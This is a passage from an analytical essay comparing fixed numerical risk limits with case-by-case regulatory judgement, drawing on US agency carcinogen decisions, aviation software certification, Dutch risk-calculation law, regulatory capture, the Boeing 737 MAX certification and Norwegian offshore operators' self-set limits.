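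| Exposed population | Lifetime risk above which agencies always acted | Lifetime risk below which they never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The whole United States | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For risks between the two lines, the decision depended mainly on cost, and agencies regulated a substance only if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved. Above the upper line, they regulated whatever the cost. Travis and colleagues had cost figures for only 23 chemicals and acknowledge that this evidence is limited, but the result is close to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance that regulation was worthwhile up to $1.5 million per life saved. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) later summarised the finding more cautiously, saying that population size and cost played varying roles for smaller risks.

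The agencies were therefore more consistent than one might expect, given that they had different laws and no common limit. But the study is weaker evidence that their decisions were predictable. Travis and colleagues drew their lines around decisions that agencies had already made, so a company applying for approval in 1982 could not have looked them up. The lines were also far apart, by a factor of 40 for small populations and 300 for the whole country. And the lower line had moved. Before 1980, people generally agreed that agencies could ignore a risk of one in a million, whatever the population, but for small populations that figure had since risen a hundredfold.

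Other reviewers of the same agencies found much less consistency. Cross, a legal scholar whom Baram quotes, reported that the Consumer Product Safety Commission would regulate a risk of three in 100,000, while OSHA would accept risks as high as eight in 1,000, almost 300 times as high. The risk level at which the EPA acted under a single pesticide law had varied a hundredfold within a few years. Cross found that the agencies had not cited their legal mandates to explain these differences.

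The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Travis and colleagues looked at the risk before regulation and whether the agency acted on it. Some of Cross's figures are for the risk that remained after regulation. An agency could act on every risk above four in a thousand and still leave some workers facing a risk of eight in a thousand, if it thought further reductions were impractical.

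Differences in the laws probably explain some of the variation too. *Federal Regulation of Cancer-Causing Chemicals*, a document of the Administrative Conference of the United States, reports that the agencies' criteria for identifying carcinogens did not conflict. It attributes the decisions that looked hard to reconcile mostly to the different instructions Congress had given the agencies. A shared number would have removed those differences only if Congress had also changed the laws.

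It was often hard to tell why an agency had decided as it did. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed three cases at the FDA and OSHA in 1987. It judged the scientific work generally adequate, but in all three cases it found the reasons for the regulatory decision unclear and poorly documented. Even when decisions follow a pattern, companies may get little guidance from it if nobody writes it down.

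### Rules that fit badly or grow old

The most familiar objection to rules is that they fit individual cases badly. Majone (1982), in *Reforming Standard-Setting*, argues that nobody can write general regulations specific enough to suit the conditions in millions of workplaces. Mandatory numbers also lead inspectors and operators to focus on a few permitted values and neglect the overall quality of the workplace.

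Lawmakers can reduce the misfit by writing a more detailed rule, such as one with separate limits for different kinds of plant. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. A more detailed rule costs more to write and apply, but it can prevent enough errors to be worthwhile. The table adds a detailed rule, also with invented costs, to the earlier example.

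| Type of law | Writing | Applying, per case | Errors, per case | Total for 30 cases | Total for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended test | 5 | 2 | 1 | 95 | 305 |
| Simple rule | 50 | 0.2 | 2 | 116 | 270 |
| Detailed rule | 80 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 128 | 240 |

With these figures, the open-ended test is cheapest up to the 53rd case and the detailed rule is cheapest after that, so the simple rule is never the cheapest. A single limit for all technologies is the simplest rule, so low cost is a better argument for a set of limits than for one universal number.

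Officials who judge each case individually also make mistakes. Dickinson gives the example of FDA staff, who can expect blame if they approve a drug that turns out to be harmful but are rarely blamed for delaying a good one, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. A fair comparison has to count such errors against the open-ended test.

Rules also become outdated. Majone points out that safety standards should change as knowledge improves, but that revisions are rare or expensive once the numbers are in legal codes. Dickinson makes the same point about today's technology law. American agencies must complete so many analyses and reviews, and prepare for so much litigation, that a rule against one form of online deception may be useless by the time it takes effect. Dickinson considers clarity in advance the greatest strength of rules, but a liability when technology changes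 quickly and rules are expensive to revise.

In the original example, a rule that becomes outdated might never save the extra 45 it cost to write. Suppose 20 cases arise each year, and the cost of the rule's errors rises by 0.2 per case each year as the technology changes. The rule saves 16 in the first year, then 12, 8 and 4, and nothing in the fifth, for a total of 40. If lawmakers could bring the rule fully up to date every two years at a cost of 10 each time, it would pay for itself in the fourth year. If each revision cost 30, it never would, because the rule saves only 28 between revisions.

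Dickinson therefore prefers broad legal principles that courts can adapt. But one of the article's examples suggests that courts can be slow as well. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids people to exceed their "authorized access" to a computer. Congress was thinking of hackers, but once computers were common in offices, employers and prosecutors used the same wording against people who had only broken workplace policies. For years, courts disagreed about whether the law covered such conduct, and employees could not be sure what its open-ended wording prohibited. The Supreme Court settled on a narrower reading in 2021.

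Majone proposes keeping numeric limits but taking most of them out of the law. In West Germany and France, inspectors used maximum concentrations for toxic substances as a guide, together with other information about each substance, and the authorities could revise the figures without new legislation. Majone says this approach needs highly qualified and incorruptible inspectors, serious penalties, a public that accepts official discretion, and workers, managers and citizens who care about the result. Many American analysts doubted it would work in the United States, where inspectors had less prestige and people were reluctant to trust officials with discretion.

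### Predictability without a fixed limit

Published decisions can make an open-ended test more predictable, because companies can see how officials treated similar cases. If 20 published decisions reduced the cost of applying the test in the original example from 2 to 1, each later case would cost 2 in total, compared with 2.2 under the rule, so the rule would never pay for itself. This works only if officials explain their reasons, and the GAO found that they had not done so clearly in any of its three cases. Published decisions also do little to help the first companies to apply, or companies whose technology differs greatly from earlier ones.

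Travis and colleagues proposed that agencies turn their past decisions into a rule by adopting the two lines, and the $2 million test for risks in between, as explicit guidelines. A company could then work out the likely decision before it built anything. For risks between the lines, the decision would depend on the cost of reducing the risk. This rule is more complicated to apply than a single limit, but the company already knows more about its own costs than the regulator does. Predictability is therefore a reason to publish the basis for decisions in advance, which can include costs and alternatives as well as risk.

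A third possibility is to fix the procedure. Majone argues that when the science is too uncertain to show which decision is correct, people should judge regulators by how they decide. One of his examples is the American "paper hearing", in which an agency publishes its evidence and methods, outsiders criticise them in writing, and the agency has to reply. A company then knows what evidence it will need and when it can object, but it still doesn't know, for example, how thick to make a tank's wall.

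Fischhoff's test of benefits and risks for every person affected would give a company more guidance, because its rules would settle the values as well as the procedure. But the company would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk to its neighbours, and both estimates could be very uncertain.

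## Is a fixed number easier to enforce?

A regulator who refuses a permit or prosecutes a company must be able to defend the decision on appeal. Supporters of fixed limits argue that a number makes this easier because the regulator has less to prove.

### What an inspector has to prove

Suppose an inspector believes a chemical plant is too dangerous. If the law sets a limit of 10⁻⁶ per year, the inspector only has to prove that the most exposed neighbour's risk is higher than that. The company cannot defend itself by pointing out that the region needs its product or that a safer design would be expensive.

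If the law instead requires the best reasonable option, the inspector has more to prove. The inspector must show that a safer option existed, such as a second shut-off valve, that the company could have used it, that it would have reduced the risk by a worthwhile amount, and that its cost was reasonable. The company knows more than the inspector about most of these points and can dispute all of them. If the inspector had an independent 90% chance of proving each point, the chance of proving all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

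But the single point about the limit may be harder to prove than the other four together. Suppose credible estimates of the neighbour's risk run from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per year, because experts disagree about how often such tanks leak. The inspector then cannot prove that the risk exceeds 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that a second valve costs £10,000 and would halve the risk, whatever it is. The harm averted is worth £20,000 on the lowest estimate and £2 million on the highest, so the company should install the valve whichever estimate is right.

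British inspectors often don't need a risk estimate. In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal account, Health and Safety Executive (HSE) official Holmes explains that companies must at least follow authoritative good practice, whatever the estimated risk at their site. The inspector then only has to show that a recognised measure is missing. Companies need a risk assessment to decide how far to reduce risk where no reliable good practice exists, which is more likely with a new technology.

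### Who bears the burden of proof?

The burden of proof can fall on the company or the regulator, whether or not the law sets a fixed number. A company that applies for approval usually has to prove its own case. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has to show the FAA that each catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable, and the FAA can refuse approval without proving the opposite. A regulator that prosecutes a company normally has to prove the offence.

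Under section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a company accused of failing in a duty to do what is reasonably practicable has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This exception to the usual burden of proof greatly helps the prosecutor, who doesn't have to prove that a better option existed at a reasonable cost.

The FAA also makes manufacturers compare options in one situation, when two failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight. Before applying any numerical criteria, the manufacturer must show that adding further protection, such as a monitor that detects the hidden failure, would be impractical. A comparison of options can thus be fairly easy to enforce if the company has to make it, although the official still depends on what the company discloses about its designs and costs.

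A threshold can also work against the regulator. In the benzene case, the workplace safety agency lost because it bore the burden of showing that the existing risk was significant.

The burden of proof matters most when neither side has much evidence, which is usual for very small probabilities.

### Why nobody can measure one in a billion

No instrument can measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour the way a speed gun measures a car's speed. The closest equivalent is to run the system for a long time and count the failures.

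Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for N hours without failing is e^(−λN). A long run without failures is therefore unlikely if λ is high, and statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N.

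By the rule of three, after N hours with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

| Rate to be shown | Test needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
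| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (about four months with 100 units) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (about 3,400 years with 100 units) |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result. In their model, an observer who has seen a program run for a certain time without failing, and who has no other evidence, should give even odds that it will run at least as long again. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing to give even odds that the program will last another billion hours.

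In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected time is 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement in reliability. They fitted a trend to records from six experimental programs. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, reaching the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about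 a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is still meaningful. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But even if the whole fleet retired without a failure, after about 100 million flight-hours, the rule of three would support only an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 30 times the requirement.

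With so little evidence, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a system's true rate is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high, and the manufacturer tests it for 10,000 hours. There is a 99% chance that the system will not fail during the test. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can show only that the rate is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the regulator has no evidence that it exceeds 10⁻⁹. If regulators accepted only test results, manufacturers could never get a system approved if they had to prove that it met the limit, and regulators could hardly ever refuse one if they had to prove that it didn't.

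Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts about such tests are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They rejected a single numerical limit for all software because a nuclear protection system of a few lines is much easier to check than an air traffic control network. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while a newly proposed reactor needed 10⁻⁹.

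### How aviation turned the number into design rules

Aviation regulators deal with this problem by breaking the number down into requirements that an inspector can check. The figure of 10⁻⁹ came from breaking down a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The FAA traces that target to the certification of Concorde, when the British authority started from a rate of one severe accident per million flight-hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these. The authority then divided the target among failure conditions, allowing each a hundredth of it, because it found analysing every hazard and adding up the results onerous and somewhat impractical.

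An inspector can now check the conditions one at a time, but nobody has to check the total. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at 10⁻⁹, would pass every check even though its total would be three times the original target.

An inspector can check the ban on catastrophic single failures by assuming that each part fails in turn and working out what happens next. The inspector doesn't need to estimate how often a part fails, because the ban applies however unlikely the failure is.

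A catastrophe should then require at least two failures, and each failure can be common enough to measure even though their probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁹. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has a 10⁻⁴ chance of having already failed unnoticed and the remaining part fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing 100 units for four months could show the 10⁻⁵ rate, and regular checks limit how long a failed backup can go unnoticed.

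Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. One leaking pipe might disable both the main part and its backup. The FAA therefore counts multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

Independence is especially hard to show for software. A manufacturer might have two teams write the same program separately and hope that they make different mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability in experiments, but by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. If each program fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one in 100 million, but if 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, both fail on one in a million.

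For complex software, which may be impossible to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts evidence about how the manufacturer developed it. The manufacturer follows a set process for writing requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process is more rigorous if a malfunction would have worse effects. Inspectors can enforce each step, but following the steps doesn't establish that the software meets the 10⁻⁹ figure.

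Littlewood and Strigini called this kind of certification insufficient. They calculated that if a development method had succeeded in all n previous projects, someone with no other evidence should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. After 20 successes, the next project would still have a 1 in 22 chance of failure. Nobody could be sure of the 20 successes either, because a success here means software that actually achieved the tiny failure rate. According to *Design for Validation*, Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British authority that had certified the Airbus A320, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the flight software on which the airliner depends.

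Some of aviation's critics share this view of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners who think it wastes resources to demand probabilities for design faults, and who would rather have better development practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between practices requires some estimate of how well they prevent accidents, and that the industry has collected little evidence of this. Another approach is to rely less on software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not allow safety assessments to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure probability had to add separate safety systems.

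The FAA drops the probability requirement where even this kind of analysis is impractical. For example, it could not define suitable scenarios for testing emergency exits and lighting against the requirement, because so many different things can lead to an evacuation. It instead requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations for exits and lighting.

The 1989 Danish study that recommended a limit of one in a million also proposed a translation of this kind for chemical plants. As the Danish Environmental Protection Agency describes it, inspectors would give each safety barrier, such as an automatic shut-off, points for reliability. Each point means a reduction in accident frequency by a factor of √10. A fault that occurs up to once a year and could lead to a death needs barriers worth 14 points, which reduce the frequency by a factor of (√10)¹⁴, or ten million, to 10⁻⁷ per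 year.

That is ten times as strict as the study's own limit on individual risk. But the points apply to each accident sequence separately, and the study did not explain how to add the sequences up. A plant with 20 sequences, each at 10⁻⁷, could therefore pass even though their combined frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Counting points is easier than estimating a risk, but a plant that passes under one method may fail under the other.

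### How the Netherlands standardised the calculation

The Netherlands put the limit into law and also prescribed how analysts must calculate the risk. A prescribed method was necessary because, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency points out, accident frequencies are very uncertain and models of the consequences differ considerably. Two competent analysts can therefore reach different figures for the same plant. If one figure is above the limit and the other below it, the limit alone can't settle the case, and a court has to choose between the experts.

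The legal definition of the risk leaves less to argue about. Under a decree published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2004), analysts assume a person who is always present and unprotected, so nobody has to establish how many hours residents spend at home or whether they would take shelter. The result is usually higher than a real resident's risk, but it is the same for everyone who might live there.

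Official manuals set out the rest of the method. One of them, the "purple book", lists standard failure rates for equipment. Since January 2008, companies have also had to use the software package SAFETI-NL. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the Dutch consider it more important for results to be comparable than to be correct in absolute terms. A company that wants to use another method needs compelling arguments. Two analysts who enter the same data about a plant should now get the same risk, so disputes are more likely to be about checkable facts, such as how much chlorine the company stores.

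On 1 January 2024, the Dutch government replaced the 2004 decree with the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (decree on the quality of the living environment) as part of a general reform of planning law. The new decree keeps the binding limit of one in a million per year for homes and other vulnerable buildings, and the accompanying regulation still prescribes SAFETI-NL. A local plan in the municipal gazette, the Gemeenteblad (2026), uses the same definition of the risk.

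Even the Dutch system depends partly on judgement. For less vulnerable buildings, such as small offices, the decree sets a value that authorities must take into account but may depart from with good reason. Someone who objects to a departure has to argue that the reason given was inadequate.

### Do the Dutch get different results?

Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared how the Netherlands and Britain regulate major industrial hazards. Both countries calculate risks and compare them with numerical criteria, but the same number can mean different things in each because their legal systems and histories differ widely. For example, 10⁻⁶ per year is a binding limit in the Netherlands but only a trigger for British nuclear inspectors. Ale was therefore surprised that land use and levels of risk ended up very similar in the two countries.

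This suggests that a country can achieve similar safety without making its number legally binding, though risks in the Netherlands might have been higher without the Dutch limit. Neither country leaves the calculation to each company's own analyst, which could help explain the result. For planning decisions near hazardous sites in Britain, the HSE calculates the risk itself, using information from the company and the local authority. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency considers this an alternative way to get consistent results, because the same experts use the same methods and data everywhere. These experts start from standard failure rates, as the Dutch do, but can adjust them after reading a site's safety report or inspecting the site.

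The 2009 Danish review found that the selected EU countries with numerical criteria agreed on a limit of about 10⁻⁶ per year for the general public. They differed more in how they made decisions, and so in what people could dispute.

| Country | How authorities assess a site | What a company or neighbour could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Prescribed method and software | The data entered, or whether to allow another method |
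| Britain | The HSE calculates the risk | The HSE's judgement about the site |
| Germany | Prescribed accident scenarios and distances, without frequencies | Whether the site matches the scenario |
| Denmark | Case by case, often with a chosen reference accident | Which accident to use |

(The last column is an inference from the methods. The review did not compare numbers of appeals or prosecutions, so it cannot show which system leads to the fewest disputes.)

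Germany's system is probably the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can measure a distance. But its prescribed scenarios leave out larger accidents, such as a tank collapsing. A site can therefore comply even if a collapse would kill people well beyond the required distance.

The Danish Environmental Protection Agency concluded that Danish authorities had set safety distances case by case and had not always considered in general how to treat very rare accidents. In 1996, for example, a Danish task force advised on safety zones around a planned gas storage facility at Tønder. It based the zones on a limited leak and left out an uncontrolled blow-out, which it considered too improbable. The agency notes that the task force did not specify the probability of either event, or whether a blow-out would have worse consequences. Neighbours who thought the zones were too small would have had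 no figure to challenge.

A number in the law may also apply only to new development. In several of the countries, authorities explicitly applied their criteria only to new plants or to new buildings near existing plants. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency thinks this was probably because existing plants already had permits, not because anyone had judged their risks acceptable.

### When everyone uses the same wrong estimate

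Standardising risk estimates makes a limit easier to enforce, but it can also make everyone repeat the same error. For example, the standard Dutch failure rates are the same for plants with and without extra safety measures.

| | Well-protected plant near houses | Badly maintained plant further away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a leak would kill a person at the nearest house | 10% | 2% |
| Calculated risk per year | 2 × 10⁻⁶: fails | 4 × 10⁻⁷: passes |
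| Actual leak frequency per year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Actual risk per year | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The authority forbids the plant that is safe enough and allows the one that is not. Both decisions would be easy to defend in court, because every analyst who followed the method would get the same result. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency adds that companies have no extra incentive to improve safety if the calculation ignores the improvement. It recommended that Danish assessments reflect the measures each site has taken. That would make the assessments more accurate but also give companies and authorities more to argue about.

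Aviation has standard assumptions too. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots make mistakes. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume the crew will respond correctly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their crews did not respond to a malfunction as the safety assessment had assumed. Congress then passed a law on aircraft certification, and the FAA's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots need to react.

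Correcting a shared method can take years. Until September 2024, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. An advisory group had recommended consistent criteria for such failures in May 2010. According to the FAA, European regulators adopted them in January 2020.

A regulator who prescribes a method therefore has to keep checking it against actual failures and accidents. Revising the method can be as important as revising the limit. If Dutch officials doubled a standard failure rate, some plants that had passed would fail, even though the legal limit would still be one in a million.

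## Do fixed thresholds resist bargaining and capture?

A prescribed method of calculation, like the Dutch one, limits what a company can dispute in court. Companies can also pressure a regulator outside court, by asking for exceptions or by gradually winning officials over. Defenders of fixed limits argue that setting a number in advance helps the regulator resist both.

### Why a sensible waiver can be a mistake

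Suppose a safety feature for a new plant would prevent harm worth 50. It would cost the company 20 to design in and 60 to add once the plant is finished.

| What the company does | Cost | Harm prevented | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the feature in | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Leaves it out and has to add it later | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Leaves it out and gets a waiver | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the plant is built without the feature, a regulator who compares the remaining options will grant a waiver, because adding the feature would cost 10 more than it is worth. A company that expects the waiver will leave the feature out of the design to save 20. Society then loses the net gain of 30, even though the regulator chose the best option still available. If nobody can waive the limit, the company must pay either 20 now or 60 later, so it includes the feature from the start.

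Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out once others have acted. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, mainly for economic policy. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people expect the government to put up dams and levees once houses are there, they will build, and the government will then have good reason to protect the houses. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by following a rule than by choosing the best action at each moment, even if it knows exactly what people want.

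The commitment can work even if the company doubts that the regulator will enforce the limit. If the company puts the probability of enforcement at q, leaving the feature out costs it 60q on average, so it will design the feature in if 60q > 20, which means q must be more than 1/3. The US Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. The Environmental Protection Agency granted a one-year delay in 1973, and Congress later postponed the full limits further. But the interim limits were strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters.

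Refusing all waivers can also harm society when new research shows that a plant is more dangerous than anyone could have known when the company designed it. The company never had the chance to add the feature cheaply, and enforcing the limit loses society 10. If a share u of cases are like this, refusing all waivers gains an average of 30(1 − u) − 10u per case, which is positive as long as u is below three quarters. A regulator who could recognise these cases would do better by granting waivers only for them, but every company has a reason to claim that its case is one of them.

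A fixed risk limit is only one way to make the commitment. A regulator who compares options could promise to judge every waiver request by what the feature would have cost at the design stage. That cost was 20 and the benefit was 50, so the regulator would refuse the waiver. Britain's duty to do what is reasonably practicable has a similar effect. The operator would have to add the feature even at a cost of 60, because 60 is not grossly disproportionate to a benefit of 50. But in both cases the regulator has to know what the feature costs, and usually has to ask the company.

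### What an industry can influence

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get regulation that benefits them, because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a requirement would cost one company £10 million and be worth £20 to each of a million residents. Together, the residents would gain twice as much as the company would lose, but the company would hire lawyers and engineers to oppose the requirement, and few residents would give up an evening to support it.

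When an official decides case by case, the company can try to influence the comparison. In the example of the safety feature, it could claim that designing the feature in would cost 55 instead of 20. An official who believed this would not require the feature, and society would again lose 30. Under a fixed limit, the company would gain nothing from the claim because the official does not consider costs.

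Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress relies on an agency to find out whether a company's costs are high or low. A company with low costs profits if Congress believes they are high, so it is willing to reward the agency for keeping quiet, for instance with future jobs for its officials. Congress can reward the agency for reporting honestly. It can also change the regulation so that the company gains less from the agency's silence, at some loss of efficiency. The model is about companies whose prices the government regulates, but a fixed safety limit takes this second approach to an extreme, because the decision no longer depends on what the agency reports about costs. The decision will therefore sometimes be wrong.

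Lawyers have made related criticisms of cost-benefit analysis. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980), Baram argued that the method was an inadequate basis for health and safety decisions, partly because agencies could use it to justify what they already wanted to do. An agency can easily do this through its choice of discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. Preventing £1 million of harm 30 years from now is worth about £412,000 today at a rate of 3% and about £131,000 at 7%. A measure that costs £250,000 therefore passes at 3% and fails at 7%, and economists have defended both rates.

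Howard Latin (1985), in *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, defended uniform requirements against reformers who wanted to tailor pollution rules to each site. Latin accepted that perfectly tailored rules would be more efficient, but argued that agencies have little information and small budgets, and that uniform requirements give officials fewer chances to bend to political pressure and companies fewer chances to obstruct regulation. Latin was comparing two imperfect systems, so the argument depends on how badly agencies would tailor the rules.

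In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, considered the same choice inside companies. He argued that an open-ended duty to manage risk gives little guidance to the people who make the final decisions, such as a control-room operator deciding whether to shut down a process, and that companies should turn their risk assessments into rules wherever they can. He extended the argument to design and investment, though he acknowledged that this was more controversial. His rules were instructions about what to do or build. An operator can follow an instruction to shut down at a certain pressure, but not one to keep the risk below 10⁻⁵ per year, so his argument supports technical rules better than it supports risk limits.

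### How pressure moves elsewhere

The main reply to all these arguments is that a fixed limit redirects pressure without removing it. Companies that can't influence individual decisions can try to influence the limit itself, the exemptions or the risk estimate.

Stigler's own evidence included fixed numbers, the maximum truck weights that American states set in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers used many trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so were most vulnerable to competition from trucks. The condition of the roads also mattered. A police officer with a scale could enforce any of these limits impartially, but interest groups had apparently helped to choose them.

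An exemption can be as valuable to a company as a looser limit. Established companies may even support a strict limit that applies only to new plants, because it protects them from competitors. Pressure on the risk estimate is harder to see, because it may take the form of several technical assumptions that each look reasonable.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX met the requirements

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, a system that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

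According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. The FAA's thresholds stayed the same, but this classification relaxed the requirement that applied to MCAS from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight-hour, a factor of 10,000. It also meant that the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply to MCAS, so the system could rely on one sensor.

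Boeing tested the assumption about pilots in a simulator, but only by making the aircraft's tail surface move as MCAS would. The Safety Board found that these tests had left out the false sensor reading, which sets off several other warnings at once. The crews of both aircraft also had to deal with those warnings. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019), which investigated the first crash, found that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Under those assumptions, using a single sensor had met all the certification requirements.

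The FAA could have questioned the classification, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. The House of Representatives' transport committee (2020) reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. It also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did this delegated work said they perceived potential undue pressure.

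During development, Boeing raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surface per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work was adequate.

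Boeing also had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor addition. According to the House committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator.

An official who compared options might have asked why MCAS did not use both of the aircraft's existing sensors. Boeing's eventual redesign compares their readings. But to ask this, the official would have depended on Boeing to explain how MCAS worked and how powerful it had become. The case is therefore evidence against leaving the assessment to the company, whether the regulator uses a fixed threshold or compares options. It also shows that a requirement as strict as 10⁻⁹, which no test can verify directly, offers little protection if the company can argue that a less strict one applies.

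### Norwegian operators that set their own limits

Norway's offshore operators have had to set their own risk limits since 1991, and AI developers now set their own in their safety frameworks. Vinnem (2021), in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* ("Should the Petroleum Safety Authority change its requirements for risk tolerance limits?"), reports that almost all the operators chose the same average limit for people on production platforms, 10 deaths per 100 million hours on board, including time off duty. For someone who spends 3,000 hours a year on a platform, this is a 3 × 10⁻⁴ risk of death per year. Most operators set the limit for the most exposed group of workers at twice the average limit.

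People spent about 55.5 million hours on Norwegian production platforms in 2020, so the average limit would have allowed five or six deaths that year. (Vinnem gives the equivalent as about one death every two years, which does not fit the other figures.) There were two fatal accidents on these platforms from 2001 to 2020. Major accidents are too rare to show up reliably in such a record, but an estimate that includes them is just over one death per 100 million hours. The operators kept their limits unchanged for more than 20 years while the risk, judged by accident statistics, fell almost tenfold.

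By then, specialists had been debating the limits for years. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) proposed managing offshore risk without such limits. They thought companies could do better by looking for cost-effective improvements, broadly defined, which would bring Norway closer to British practice.

*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) uses expected utility to argue that the authorities should set any risk limits. An example with invented numbers, treating utility as money, illustrates the argument. Suppose a safety barrier costs 30 and reduces the chance of a major accident over a platform's lifetime from 4% to 1%. An accident would cost the operator 600, and society as a whole, including the operator, 2,000. The barrier is then worth 3% × 600 = 18 to the operator and 3% × 2,000 = 60 to society.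 Because the barrier costs more than it is worth to the operator, the operator won't buy it voluntarily and will set its own limit at 4% or higher to avoid having to. An authority that counts the full loss would choose a limit between 1% and 4%, and the operator would have to install the barrier.

The regulator, PTIL/PSA (now Havtil), also had doubts, because many risk analyses only confirmed that a platform was within limits it clearly met. It commissioned a review from the consultancy Proactima. In that review, *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria"), Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) found few if any examples of operators tightening their limits over time. An operator that did so would have to meet the tighter limits whatever the cost, and could not foresee the consequences. They regarded weak limits as the right choice from a company's point of view.

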